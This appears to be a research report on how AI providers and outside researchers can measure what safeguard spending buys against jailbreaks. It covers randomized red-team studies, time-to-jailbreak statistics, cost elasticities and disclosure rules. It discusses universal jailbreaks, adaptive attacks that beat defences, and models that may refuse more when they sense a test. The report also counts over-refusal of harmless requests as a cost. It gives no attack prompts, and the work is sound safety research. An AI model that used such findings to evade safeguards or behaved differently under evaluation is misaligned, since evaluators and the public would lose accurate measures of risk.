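A provider can measure what its safety spending achieves without comparing itself with rivals. It knows what it spent, and it can have people attack two versions of the same model that differ only in their safeguards. If one version reliably takes much longer to break, the safeguards are almost certainly the reason. The provider can then express the return as the extra effort an attack takes for each extra dollar spent, or as the losses avoided per dollar. Losses are much harder to estimate, and for the worst kinds of misuse they fall mostly on people outside the company.

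### A controlled study inside the company

The provider could proceed as follows:

1. List what each safeguard costs, including delays and lost sales, in a ledger like the one above.
2. Fix the threat and the attacker's budget, such as a biology graduate with 20 hours and $500 of model access.
3. Write down what counts as a successful attack and how to analyse the results.
4. Build versions of one model with each safeguard on or off, and at several levels of spending.
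5. Assign red-teamers to the versions at random, without telling them or the graders which version is which.
6. Run a set of held-out attacks against every version.
7. Measure how often each version refuses harmless requests.

Staff can switch off a classifier in minutes to test the system without it. Adversarial training can't be switched off, so they can instead copy the model just before that training and give the copy the same amount of ordinary training, which keeps the general effect of extra training out of the comparison. To create several levels of spending, the provider can train versions of a classifier on a quarter, half and all of its data, or keep a copy of the system after each round of red-teaming and repair.

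Random assignment matters because testers differ so much in skill. If the best ones choose the version that looks most interesting, its safeguards will seem weaker than they are. If only a few experts are available, the provider should randomise them separately from the less experienced testers, so that each version gets its share of both.

Keeping testers from knowing which version they are attacking is harder. A message saying that a filter has blocked the answer shows that the classifier is on, so every version should display the same plain refusal. An answer that stops in mid-sentence can still reveal the classifier. The provider can check whether testers could tell the versions apart by asking them at the end to guess which one they attacked.

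GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report on safeguards for each major deployment, so a provider with a chat app and an API would need to test both.

### Testing safeguards together

Developers are adopting layered safeguards, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), but it is unclear which combination is best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes no claim about which is best in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

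Testing safeguards one at a time doesn't show how much protection they give together. Suppose an expert needs one hour to break an unprotected model, and four hours to break one with only refusal training or only a classifier. Breaking a model with both might still take four hours if the two safeguards stop the same attacks, or sixteen if each multiplies the time by four.

In the four-hour case, a provider that switches off one safeguard at a time from the complete system will find that removing either one makes no difference. If it then removes both to save money, the time falls to one hour. Testing a safeguard on its own can also hide its value. McDonald and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore text in images helped mainly after heavy adversarial training, so testing the instruction alone would have made it look useless.

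A provider can divide the credit between safeguards by averaging what each one adds across every order in which they could be added. In the four-hour case, the first safeguard adds three hours and the second adds nothing, whichever order the provider chooses, so each gets credit for an hour and a half. Economists call this the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to share credit but a poor guide to what to cut, because the provider could drop either one alone and lose nothing.

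Testing every combination of two safeguards requires four versions of the model, and five safeguards require 32. Every search provides information about every safeguard, which reduces the number of testers needed. If 120 testers attack four versions in equal numbers, 60 face the classifier and 60 don't. However, finding out whether the classifier helps more when refusal training is present takes about four times as many testers as detecting an average effect of the same size. A provider with many safeguards will probably have to test only the combinations it might deploy.

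### When some testers never succeed

Some testers will run out of time without finding a jailbreak. Leaving them out makes strong safeguards look weak, because only the quick searches remain. Counting them as successes at the time limit also understates the safeguards' strength, though by less. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They treat these patients as "censored", meaning that they survived at least as long as they were observed.

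*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to attacks on AI agents. It counts the attack plans tried before the first success, up to a limit of ten, and treats cases with no success by then as censored. A provider can do the same with hours instead of attack plans.

In an invented example, a provider spends $2 million on safeguards for one version of a model and $4 million on safeguards for another. Eight testers attack each version for up to 20 hours. Seven break the $2 million version, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 hours, and one reaches the limit without breaking it. Five break the $4 million version, after 4, 7, 10, 12 and 18 hours. Of the other three, two reach the limit and one falls ill after 8 hours.

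The table shows the Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard for such data, applied to the $4 million version. Each time a tester succeeds, the method multiplies the previous share of unsuccessful searches by the fraction of remaining testers who did not succeed at that moment.

| Hour | Testers still searching | What happens | Estimated share without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | One success | 7/8 = 0.875 |
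| 7 | 7 | One success | 0.875 × 6/7 = 0.75 |
| 8 | 6 | One tester falls ill | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | One success | 0.75 × 4/5 = 0.60 |
| 12 | 4 | One success | 0.60 × 3/4 = 0.45 |
| 18 | 3 | One success | 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.30 |
| 20 | 2 | Time limit | 0.30 |

The share first falls to half or less at hour 12, so the median time is 12 hours. The same calculation gives 3 hours for the $2 million version. The average of the five successful searches on the $4 million version is only 10.2 hours.

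If fewer than half the searches succeed, there may be no median to report. The provider can then compare the restricted mean, which is the average time spent searching up to the limit. Here it is 6.8 hours for the $2 million version and 13.4 for the $4 million one. Talokar and colleagues use a reversed version of this measure, which is higher when attacks succeed earlier.

A provider could also compare hazards, meaning the chance of success per hour among testers still searching. Testers found seven jailbreaks in 54 hours of work on the $2 million version and five in 99 hours on the other, or one every 7.7 hours and one every 19.8 hours. The hazard ratio is about 0.39 if the chance of success stays constant over time. The Cox model, a common statistical method, doesn't require that assumption and can compare results within each task, so a version doesn't look weak because its testers got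 easier tasks. Talokar and colleagues use it to separate the effect of a conversation's language from that of the task's difficulty. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) takes a similar approach to a different failure, the first wrong answer a model gives under pressure, and accounts for the question's subject and difficulty.

The attacker's time appears to have risen fourfold based on the medians, and by a factor of 2.6 based on the hazards. Neither estimate is precise, because there were so few searches. The 95% interval for the second runs from about 0.8 to 8, so the extra $2 million might have made the model eight times harder to break or not helped at all.

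### How many testers are enough?

Medical statisticians use Schoenfeld's formula to plan trials with this kind of data:

successes needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (p × (1 − p) × (ln HR)²)

Here p is the share of testers given one of the versions, HR is the hazard ratio the study should be able to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. *A sample size planning approach* divides the result by the share of uncensored searches to get the number of participants. The table assumes that the provider splits its testers equally between two versions and that 60% of the testers succeed.

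| Rise in attacker's time | Successes needed | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 17 | 29 |
| Twofold | 66 | 110 |
| By a quarter | 630 | 1,050 |

A study with 110 testers is realistic, since OpenAI had 127 paid workers attack GPT-5-Mini. Paying each tester $150 an hour for at most 20 hours would cost no more than $330,000, about 2% of the spending in the invented ledger. Biology specialists are scarcer, so for biological misuse the provider might have to let each tester attack several versions.

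Small improvements can require very large tests to detect. In medicine, for example, *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* calculates that a heart-failure trial with a hazard ratio of about 0.85 would need 1,156 deaths or hospital admissions. If a provider with strong safeguards makes a change that adds only 25% to the attacker's time, it could easily spend more on detecting the improvement than on making it. Automated attackers can run many more searches than people can, but the results measure resistance to automated attacks, which may differ from resistance to human attackers.

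### The elasticity of the attacker's cost

The attacker's cost can be in hours and the provider's in dollars, so it helps to compare percentage changes. The elasticity of the attacker's cost is

elasticity = ln(c₂ / c₁) / ln(s₂ / s₁)

where c₁ and c₂ are the attacker's cost before and after a change in safeguards, and s₁ and s₂ are the provider's spending. If spending rises from $2 million to $4 million and the median time from 3 to 12 hours,

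elasticity = ln(4) / ln(2) = 2

Around these levels, 1% more spending raises the attacker's cost by about 2%, which is an elasticity of about 2. An elasticity above 1 means the attacker's cost grows by a larger percentage than the provider's. The slope that Howe and colleagues measured is the elasticity of the attacker's compute with respect to the defender's, and it was below 1 for every model size they studied.

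An elasticity is only as precise as the ratios used to calculate it. In the example, using hazards instead of medians gives an elasticity of 1.4, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.0. A provider that reported the median-based estimate of 2 on its own would greatly overstate the evidence from 16 testers.

The result also depends on which costs the provider counts. If it left out $2 million of staff time that both versions required, spending rose from $4 million to $6 million, and the same test results give an elasticity of 3.4. The provider should decide which costs to count before anyone sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose the total that makes the return look best.

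Elasticities can also change as spending grows. If another $4 million raised the median only from 12 to 15 hours, the elasticity between $4 million and $8 million would be 0.3. Testing at least three levels of spending would show whether the elasticity changes. The formula doesn't work for a comparison with no spending, because it would require dividing by zero, but the provider can instead report the median number of hours with and without the safeguards.

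### The price of refusing harmless requests

A provider can make almost any model harder to attack by blocking more requests. The fairest way to compare versions is therefore to adjust each one before testing until it refuses the same share of a realistic sample of harmless requests, say 0.1%. This only requires moving the threshold if the safeguard is a classifier, but it can be impractical for safeguards built into the model, because each adjustment may require more training.

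Otherwise the provider can put a price on the extra refusals. If a version wrongly blocks 5,000 more requests a day and each costs 20 cents in lost business, the provider loses $365,000 a year. Adding this to the $4 million lowers the elasticity in the example from 2 to about 1.8. To estimate the price, the provider could vary the threshold slightly among randomly chosen customers and see how many cancel. This would still leave out customers' own losses, such as an afternoon of a biologist's work.

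Which safeguard is best can depend on how much each one lowers performance on harmless tasks. Talokar and colleagues tested defences on a Qwen3 agent and found that a written safety instruction cut its scores on harmful tasks by 37% on average, but also lowered its scores on harmless ones by about 6%. A separate moderation service cut harmful scores by only 10%, with almost no effect on harmless tasks. A provider that rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer the moderation service.

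### How much spending is enough?

Even a precise elasticity doesn't tell a provider when to stop spending. For this it needs to know what an attack would cost. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, developed the best-known economic model of the problem. A company spends z on security, and S(z) is the chance that an attack then succeeds. With no extra spending, this chance is v. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The company wants to maximise

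net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

It should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar helps less than the one before. One of the two families of curves they study is

S(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β describe how productive the spending is. The best amount to spend is

z* = ((v × β × α × L)^(1/(β + 1)) − 1) / α

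For a provider with v = 0.5, L = $100 million, α = 1 per million dollars and β = 1, the formula gives √50 − 1, or about $6.1 million.

| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $50 million | $50 million |
| $1 million | 25% | $25 million | $26 million |
| $3 million | 12.5% | $12.5 million | $15.5 million |
| $6.1 million | 7.0% | $7.0 million | $13.1 million |
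| $12 million | 3.8% | $3.8 million | $15.8 million |

The first $6.1 million saves about $43 million, a return of seven to one. The next $5.9 million saves only $3.2 million, less than it costs. A provider that looked only at its average return would miss this loss, because the whole $12 million saves about $46 million.

The provider can estimate S(z) from the controlled study. In the example with 16 testers, a 20-hour attacker has an 87.5% chance of success against the $2 million version and a 70% chance against the $4 million one. With results at several spending levels, the provider can see which curve fits. It would still have to estimate the loss, L, from lawsuits, lost customers and incident response, and that estimate would be mostly guesswork.

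Gordon and Loeb proved that for both of their families of curves, the best amount to spend is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra security. It is 12% in the example, and it can't exceed 25% when β is 1. They also found that the weakest systems aren't always the best place to spend. For their second family, v^(αz + 1), a company facing a $400,000 loss should spend nothing if an attack's chance of success is below about 10% or above about 70%, given their value of α. If cyber safeguards follow a curve like this, a provider might get more for its money in a domain that is easier to protect.

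The 37% limit does not always hold. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) shows that some curves relating risk to spending meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions yet justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Suppose the expected loss is $50 million and spending $50 million on safety would almost eliminate the risk. If the remaining risk is roughly proportional to the square of the amount by which spending falls short of $50 million, the best spend is about $25 million. Relaxing a technical condition on the curve's smoothness lets the best spend approach 100% of the expected loss. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which depart further from the original assumptions.

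Gordon and Loeb also note that their limit applies only if new security measures have no fixed costs. This is a serious problem for language models, because a classifier may stop nothing until the provider has spent millions building it. A curve that starts flat and then drops steeply would probably describe such a safeguard better, and a provider that spent too little to reach the steep part would get no return.

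### Losses that fall on outsiders

Gordon and Loeb count only the company's own losses, and they exclude catastrophes and the protection of public assets. If someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the provider's customers. Suppose such an attack would cost the provider $100 million and society as a whole, including the provider, $10 billion. With the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives an optimal safety budget of $6.1 million for the provider and $69.7 million for society, more than eleven times as much.

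Even the larger figure is probably too low. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, which is reasonable for a stolen customer list. But few people would accept a 1% chance of a million deaths as readily as 10,000 certain ones, and aversion to risk increases the best amount to spend. Courts and legislators can bring a provider's interests closer to society's by making it pay for harm to outsiders. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, so with liability alone it would still spend too little on preventing the worst cases.

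The model also treats the threat as fixed, although strong safeguards may send attackers to a rival, in which case the provider's private return exceeds the social return. Willemson notes that the model leaves out how security raises the attacker's cost, which is what a controlled study measures. For catastrophic misuse, a provider would do better to set a minimum cost for the attacker and find the cheapest way to reach it than to rely on an estimate of its own losses.

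### Attackers who keep getting cheaper

A safeguard can become stronger and still offer less protection than it did a year before, because attackers improve too. The provider can separate the two effects by testing with both a frozen and a current attacker. The frozen attacker must be an automated program, because people learn. The provider archives it together with the model that runs it, preferably an open-weight model that no other company can withdraw. The current attacker uses the best tools available at the time of the test.

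The price of AI itself shows how much this could matter. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose an automated attacker needs $1,000 to break this year's system, and that new safeguards would raise this to $8,000 at this year's prices. If the attacker's costs fall 13-fold, breaking the new system next year will cost about $615:

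| | Frozen attacker, this year's prices | Current attacker, next year |
|---|---|---|
| Old safeguards | $1,000 | $77 |
| New safeguards | $8,000 | $615 |

The safeguards made the system eight times harder to attack, but a real attacker would pay 38% less than the year before. A provider that tested only with the current attacker might conclude that its money was wasted, even though the cost of an attack would have dropped to $77 without the new safeguards. If it tested only with the frozen attacker, it would greatly overestimate how well its customers are protected.

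To keep the attacker's cost from falling, this provider would have to make its system 13 times harder to break every year. It would have to multiply its spending by 3.6 each year if the elasticity were 2, or by 169 if it were 0.5. No company could afford the second rate for long, so the provider would have to find more efficient safeguards instead, as Anthropic did when it redesigned its classifiers.

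The 13-fold figure doesn't directly apply to attacks, because it comes from five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye also warn against treating it as exact. They found that the price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. An attack that needs the newest capabilities could therefore become cheaper much faster than one that an older model can carry out.

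Other price measures show much smaller declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an economic study from Oxford, estimates that quality-adjusted AI prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens. An attack is also a task to complete, so falling prices may help attackers less than the benchmark prices suggest.

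Human work also limits how far the cost of an attack falls as AI gets cheaper. If breaking a system takes $900 of expert time and $100 of AI, a 13-fold fall in AI prices lowers the total only to about $908. But the cost could drop suddenly if AI replaces the expert. Repeating the test with a current attacker is therefore more reliable than adjusting old results by any price index.

### How the study can mislead

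Developers may tune their safeguards to the test, even unintentionally, especially if next year's budget depends on the result. Another team should therefore keep the held-out attacks secret and replace them after each study. The Qwen3 comparison described earlier shows why the set should include several classes of attack. Each study also needs adaptive attacks, which got past 12 defences more than 90% of the time in research cited by Ehghaghi and colleagues.

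Testers get faster with practice. If everyone attacks the old version first and practice halves their search time, a new version that is twice as hard to break will seem no better. Giving each tester only one version avoids this. If there are too few testers for that, the provider can randomise the order and analyse first attempts separately. Testers should not share their findings during the study, because one person's jailbreak could end everyone else's search within minutes.

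Testers who give up are another source of error. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that people who leave early would have had the same chance of success as those who stay. That assumption is reasonable in studies of illness, but testers who quit because they are making no progress would probably have needed longer than average, so the method makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. Paying testers by the hour, with a bonus for success, gives them a reason to continue.

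A provider also needs to record testers' hours carefully. For Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming programme, Sharma and colleagues estimated the total by dividing time into short intervals and counting those in which a tester sent at least one query. They chose the interval length to match the hours that testers reported in a survey, and warn that testers may have overstated them. The estimate could also include time when a program was sending queries unattended. A provider that plans its study in advance can have testers start and stop a timer, and can log automated queries separately.

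The model may detect that it is being tested and refuse more often than it would with a customer, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. To check for this, the provider can place the same requests in a benchmark-like setting and in realistic customer conversations, then compare the refusal rates. If the rates differ, the realistic setting is the better guide. Where possible, testers should also use normal customer accounts with the usual monitoring and bans in force, since a ban can cut an attack short.

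## How could outside researchers measure the relationship?

Outside researchers can follow several providers over time, study what happens when a provider launches a safeguard on a known date, or build safeguards themselves on an open-weight model. They can't switch a provider's safeguards on and off, and most will never see its financial accounts. Launch studies are probably the most promising way to study commercial systems because they don't require spending figures, but without those figures they can't show how much robustness additional spending adds.

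### Following providers over time

A panel study tests the same providers repeatedly and checks whether those that invest more between tests become harder to break. A standard equation for this is

ln(C) = β × ln(S) + provider + domain + date + error

C is the effort an attack requires for one provider, domain and date, measured in expert hours or, by FAR.AI's method, in dollars. S is a stand-in for investment, such as the number of safeguard staff, and β is the elasticity of C with respect to S. The provider term accounts for whatever stays the same about a company, such as an unusually talented team. The domain term accounts for lasting differences in difficulty between kinds of misuse, and the date term for improvements in attack methods that affect all providers.

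Suppose one provider doubles its safeguard staff between two tests, and the time needed to break its model rises from 2 hours to 6. A second provider keeps its staff constant, and the time rises from 2 hours to 3. The date term accounts for the 1.5-fold rise that both share, which leaves a twofold rise for the first provider. Its staff also doubled, so β is 1.

A single round of tests is not enough to estimate β if S is one number for the whole company, because the provider terms would account for every difference between companies. Dropping those terms would bring back the problem that talent or experience might explain the differences.

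It is tempting to make up for the small number of companies by testing more domains. Timm and colleagues tested five domains at each of four providers, which gives 20 results. They found universal jailbreaks in four of the five domains at both Google and SpaceX, and in none at Anthropic or OpenAI. Results from one provider resemble each other because its domains share a model, a safeguard team and much of the training. The same jailbreak can also work in several domains, and the expert-built ones were especially likely to work in three or more. The number of independent results that would carry the same information about differences between providers is

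effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of results, m the number per provider, and ρ the correlation between results from the same provider. For FAR.AI's pattern of successes and failures, ρ is about 0.66, so the 20 results are worth about 5.5 independent ones. Someone who treated them as 20 would report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be. Testing ten domains instead of five would raise the effective number only to 5.8, if the correlation stayed the same.

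Researchers can avoid this mistake by shuffling whole companies instead of single results. With only four providers, however, even a perfect match between the rankings by spending and by robustness would happen by chance at least one time in 24.

Random error in the measure of investment also biases β towards zero. If half of the variation in recorded staff numbers comes from new job titles and reorganisations, the estimate will be about half the true value. Providers often hire after an embarrassing jailbreak, which can make investment look harmful. Comparing each test with staff numbers from six months earlier reduces this problem, unless the provider hired because it expected stronger attacks.

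The test has to stay comparable from one round to the next. FAR.AI plans to add new models as companies release them and to revise its methods from time to time. The date term removes the effect of a revision only if the revision affects every provider equally, so testers should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one round.

### Studying a safeguard's launch

Extra domains are much more useful when a provider protects some of them and not others. Researchers can then measure how the attacker's cost changes in a covered domain when a safeguard launches, and use an uncovered domain to estimate what would have happened anyway. Economists call this a difference-in-differences study. In an invented case, experts need the following times to find a universal jailbreak:

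| | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered domain | 0.5 hours | 5 hours | 10-fold |
| Uncovered domain | 0.2 hours | 0.4 hours | 2-fold |

effect = (5 / 0.5) / (0.4 / 0.2) = 10 / 2 = 5

Without the safeguard, the time needed to break the model in the covered domain would presumably have doubled too, from half an hour to one hour. It rose to five hours instead, so the safeguard made the model take five times as long to break in that domain.

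This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Without the safeguard, the attacker's time would have changed by the same factor in both domains.
- Nothing else that affected only one of the domains changed at the same time.
- The testers were equally skilled and had the same resources before and after.
- The safeguard had no effect on the uncovered domain.

Earlier measurements can help check the first assumption. If the time in the covered domain doubled in the period before the launch while the time in the uncovered domain stayed the same, a continuation of that trend would explain a twofold difference. The safeguard's own effect would then be about 2.5-fold.

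The last assumption fails when there is spillover. For example, a classifier that looks for signs of a jailbreak may also stop some attacks in domains it wasn't built for. If that was the only reason the uncovered domain improved, the safeguard's true effect was tenfold, and the study underestimates it by half. Spillover can also make the study overestimate the effect. Suppose the provider moved staff from the uncovered domain to build the safeguard, and the time there would otherwise have risen to 0.8 hours. The general improvement would then be fourfold, and the safeguard's effect only 2.5-fold. Researchers can look for spillover by using several comparison domains, some closely related to the covered one and others very different. If only the related ones improve, spillover is a likely reason.

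Estimating the fivefold effect in the invented example precisely would also require many searches. If search times are exponentially distributed, ten searches in each of the four cells give a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 17 for the effect. Forty searches in each cell, or 160 in all, narrow the interval to between 2.7 and 9.3.

Anthropic introduced classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT agent that July. Both launches would suit such a study. The safeguards focused on weapons of mass destruction, so researchers could use a domain such as fraud as the comparison. They could also use OpenAI's models from before July to see how robustness to biological misuse was changing at a company that hadn't yet launched its new defences.

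Neither launch is ideal, because each company introduced a new product on the same day as its new safeguards. The comparison domain removes the effect of a new model only if that effect was equal in both domains. ChatGPT agent is the harder case, since it was a new kind of product with no earlier version to test. The comparison also requires test results for the older systems from before the launch. Davies reported a gap between biological misuse and other harmful content, but only from after the launch, so it could partly reflect a difference that existed before any safeguard.

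Comparison domains are also becoming scarcer. By July 2026, Anthropic's systems blocked every direct request from FAR.AI in all five domains, so none of them would be a good comparison for Anthropic's next launch. Researchers who want to study future launches should start measuring less protected domains now.

### Rebuilding safeguards at known cost

Outside researchers can add safety measures to a model themselves and track the investment. They take an open-weight model, add classifiers or adversarial training, and record the staff time and computing they use. They then have people attack versions with different amounts of investment. The comparison between Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version already has this form, and it would become a small study of investment if it included the cost of the extra training.

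In an invented study, four versions give these results:

| Spending on safeguards | Median time to break | Elasticity since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.0 hours | |
| $20,000 | 1.9 hours | 0.93 |
| $40,000 | 3.4 hours | 0.84 |
| $80,000 | 5.5 hours | 0.69 |

More spending always increases the time an attacker needs, but each doubling of spending increases it by a smaller percentage. A panel study would need many years of good data to detect this pattern.

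Testers should access the model only through an interface like a commercial provider's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for biological AI models, explains that monitoring and output screening cannot be enforced once attackers have the model's parameters.

Comparisons between designs should carry over to commercial systems better than the numbers do. If a classifier that reads the request and answer together beats two separate ones on several open-weight models of different sizes, it will probably also beat them on a closed model. A finding that two safeguards stop mostly the same attacks should carry over too. The hours and dollars depend on the model, local labour prices and the team's skill. The elasticity carries over only within the range tested. A large provider may already spend a hundred times the top figure in the table, where the curve could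 be flat.

A replica also has no customers. Providers can train classifiers on real conversations and measure over-refusal on real traffic, while academics usually have to rely on public datasets. Providers can also look for attackers across millions of accounts, which a research team doesn't have. A replica may therefore underestimate what a commercial provider achieves with the same money.

Replicas make attacks much easier to publish. Researchers can train the model to refuse a harmless subject, as Nikolić and colleagues did with mathematics, and then share every successful attack on the replica's classifiers without revealing anything dangerous about weapons. The attack methods could still work on other systems, so researchers would need to warn commercial providers before releasing them.

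### Systems that change during the test

Providers can change commercial systems without notice, for example by adjusting a classifier's threshold while keeping the model's name. This may have happened when one Anthropic model suddenly began answering many more of SecureBio's harmless biology questions. If this happens partway through a study, the researchers will have tested two different systems.

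Researchers can detect large changes by sending the same set of requests every day. If a model answers about 37% of 200 harmless prompts, two days' results will rarely differ by more than 10 percentage points by chance, so a 20-point jump would be clear within a day. Detecting smaller changes takes more prompts or several days of results. The results show where to divide the data, but not what the provider changed.

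Outsiders also have trouble separating the effects of different safeguards. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on biological tasks, some routine and some with a concealed threat. Providers' filters blocked so many requests that the agent itself could assess the task in only a fraction of the runs. Such results help evaluate the whole product, but they provide little evidence of whether the money spent on training the model was worthwhile.

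Account bans also make robustness harder to measure. They are part of the defence, but each one ends a search, often when the tester is making progress, so the usual methods for handling unfinished searches give misleading results. Researchers can report the time needed to find a jailbreak with and without bans. Suppose a tester needs five hours of attempts, the provider closes the account after every hour of attempts, and arranging access again takes two hours. The four bans before the tester succeeds add eight hours, so the attack takes 13 hours instead of 5. Researchers need the provider's permission to measure both times, since few will want to lose their accounts or break the rules for opening new ones.

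### Legal risk and missing channels

Permission to run these tests is hard to get. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that looking for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. Legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security programmes. A university lawyer could reasonably advise against the study.

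Someone who finds a serious jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to do so, while Google DeepMind, SpaceX's AI division and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceX's AI division, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Governments have had no better system. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes how concerns about the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable model reached officials through informal contacts.

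The existing routes can also distort research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks require testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Suppose testers find ten jailbreaks at each of two providers, but only the first has such a programme, and its agreement covers eight of the ten. The public record will show two jailbreaks for the first provider and ten for the second. The providers with bounties also appear to invest most, so a study based on published jailbreaks would exaggerate the benefits of investment.

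The bias can also differ between domains at one company. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement, lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, and allows them to tell other affected companies. Researchers who counted published jailbreaks in a launch study could therefore mistake secrecy about biology for strong biological safeguards. Researchers should run their own searches where they can and count failures as well as successes.

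Publishing everything would be dangerous, because a working jailbreak for biological weapons could be misused until every affected provider has fixed it. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report and gave the companies the full version in advance. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version. This is a sensible compromise, although other outsiders can't fully check the results. Researchers can also publish a digital fingerprint of their attack set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Reviewers who later see the attacks can use it to confirm that the team didn't replace any that gave unwelcome results.

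### Remedies proposed in 2026

In June 2026, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, made seven recommendations for judging safeguards against biological misuse. Besides reporting on each major deployment separately, companies would:

- use shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and refusal rates on harmless prompts;
- report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs afterwards;
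- specify how the safeguards will get stronger as models become more helpful for biology;
- explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings;
- give vetted scientists wider access, with extra oversight if they relax the model's restrictions.

The first two would help panel studies most, because they would make C comparable between companies. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, is one candidate for a shared test, although researchers would still need held-out attacks. GovAI also suggests combining results into "safeguard levels", which could help a regulator but are too coarse for measuring returns. If one level covered 2 to 20 hours of expert work, a provider could make its model ten times harder to break and stay at the same level.

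GovAI's proposal covers the results of safety investment but not the amount. GovAI also acknowledges that current evaluations focus on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release, where some providers may spend a lot.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose protected disclosure. Non-disclosure agreements would cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed waiting period. They could also warn governments and other affected developers. Companies would publish their criteria for severity and accept reports all year. Later, an independent clearing house would receive reports, grade them consistently and alert every affected company. It would also publish how often each model is jailbroken, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

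Software security has had a similar arrangement since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began handling reports of vulnerabilities. In July 2026, academics from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. FLARE-AI still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

A clearing house would give researchers a much better record of robustness, but its counts, like bounty payments, would also depend on how many people tried to break the models. The time a provider takes to fix a reported vulnerability is less sensitive to the number of testers, and providers can shorten it directly by adding staff.

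Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's, could learn the most. Anthropic plans to allow this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time, and proposed a common way to describe levels of access. An embedded evaluator could see the ledger, run the controlled study described in the previous section, and publish only the elasticity and its margin of error.

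The company would still control who gets access and, in many cases, what they may publish. An evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill for the next study may hesitate to report that an expensive safeguard achieved nothing. A contract that guarantees publication of the main result, whatever it is, would reduce this problem. The UK AISI recommends a less intrusive step, in which developers show outside reviewers their full argument that their safeguards are adequate and perhaps publish an edited version.

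### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring evidence of robustness. Signing is voluntary, but signatories that provide the most advanced models must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks, and test this in their evaluations. They must also give the people responsible for managing risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing resources. The code sets no minimum amount and doesn't require providers to publish what they spend.

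The code requires providers to offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. With both versions, an evaluator can measure how much protection the safeguards add in total and how much a jailbreak reduces the accuracy of the model's answers. To separate the effects of individual safeguards, the evaluator would need more versions, which the code doesn't guarantee.

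Providers may not retaliate against these evaluators for their work if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. Providers also may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are far better for research than a permanent non-disclosure agreement. However, providers set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and they don't have to offer this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Charnock and colleagues also criticise the code for not specifying what appropriate access means in practice.

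Most of the useful information goes to the EU's AI Office. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the office a report describing its safeguards, their limitations, and the resources it gave its evaluation teams. Signatories must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The public gets only summaries, and only where they are necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. The AI Office is therefore better placed than any academic to run a panel study, but it would need to ask for comparable amounts, not just descriptions of resources.

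The code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For companies that sign, the Commission says it will focus on whether they keep to the code.

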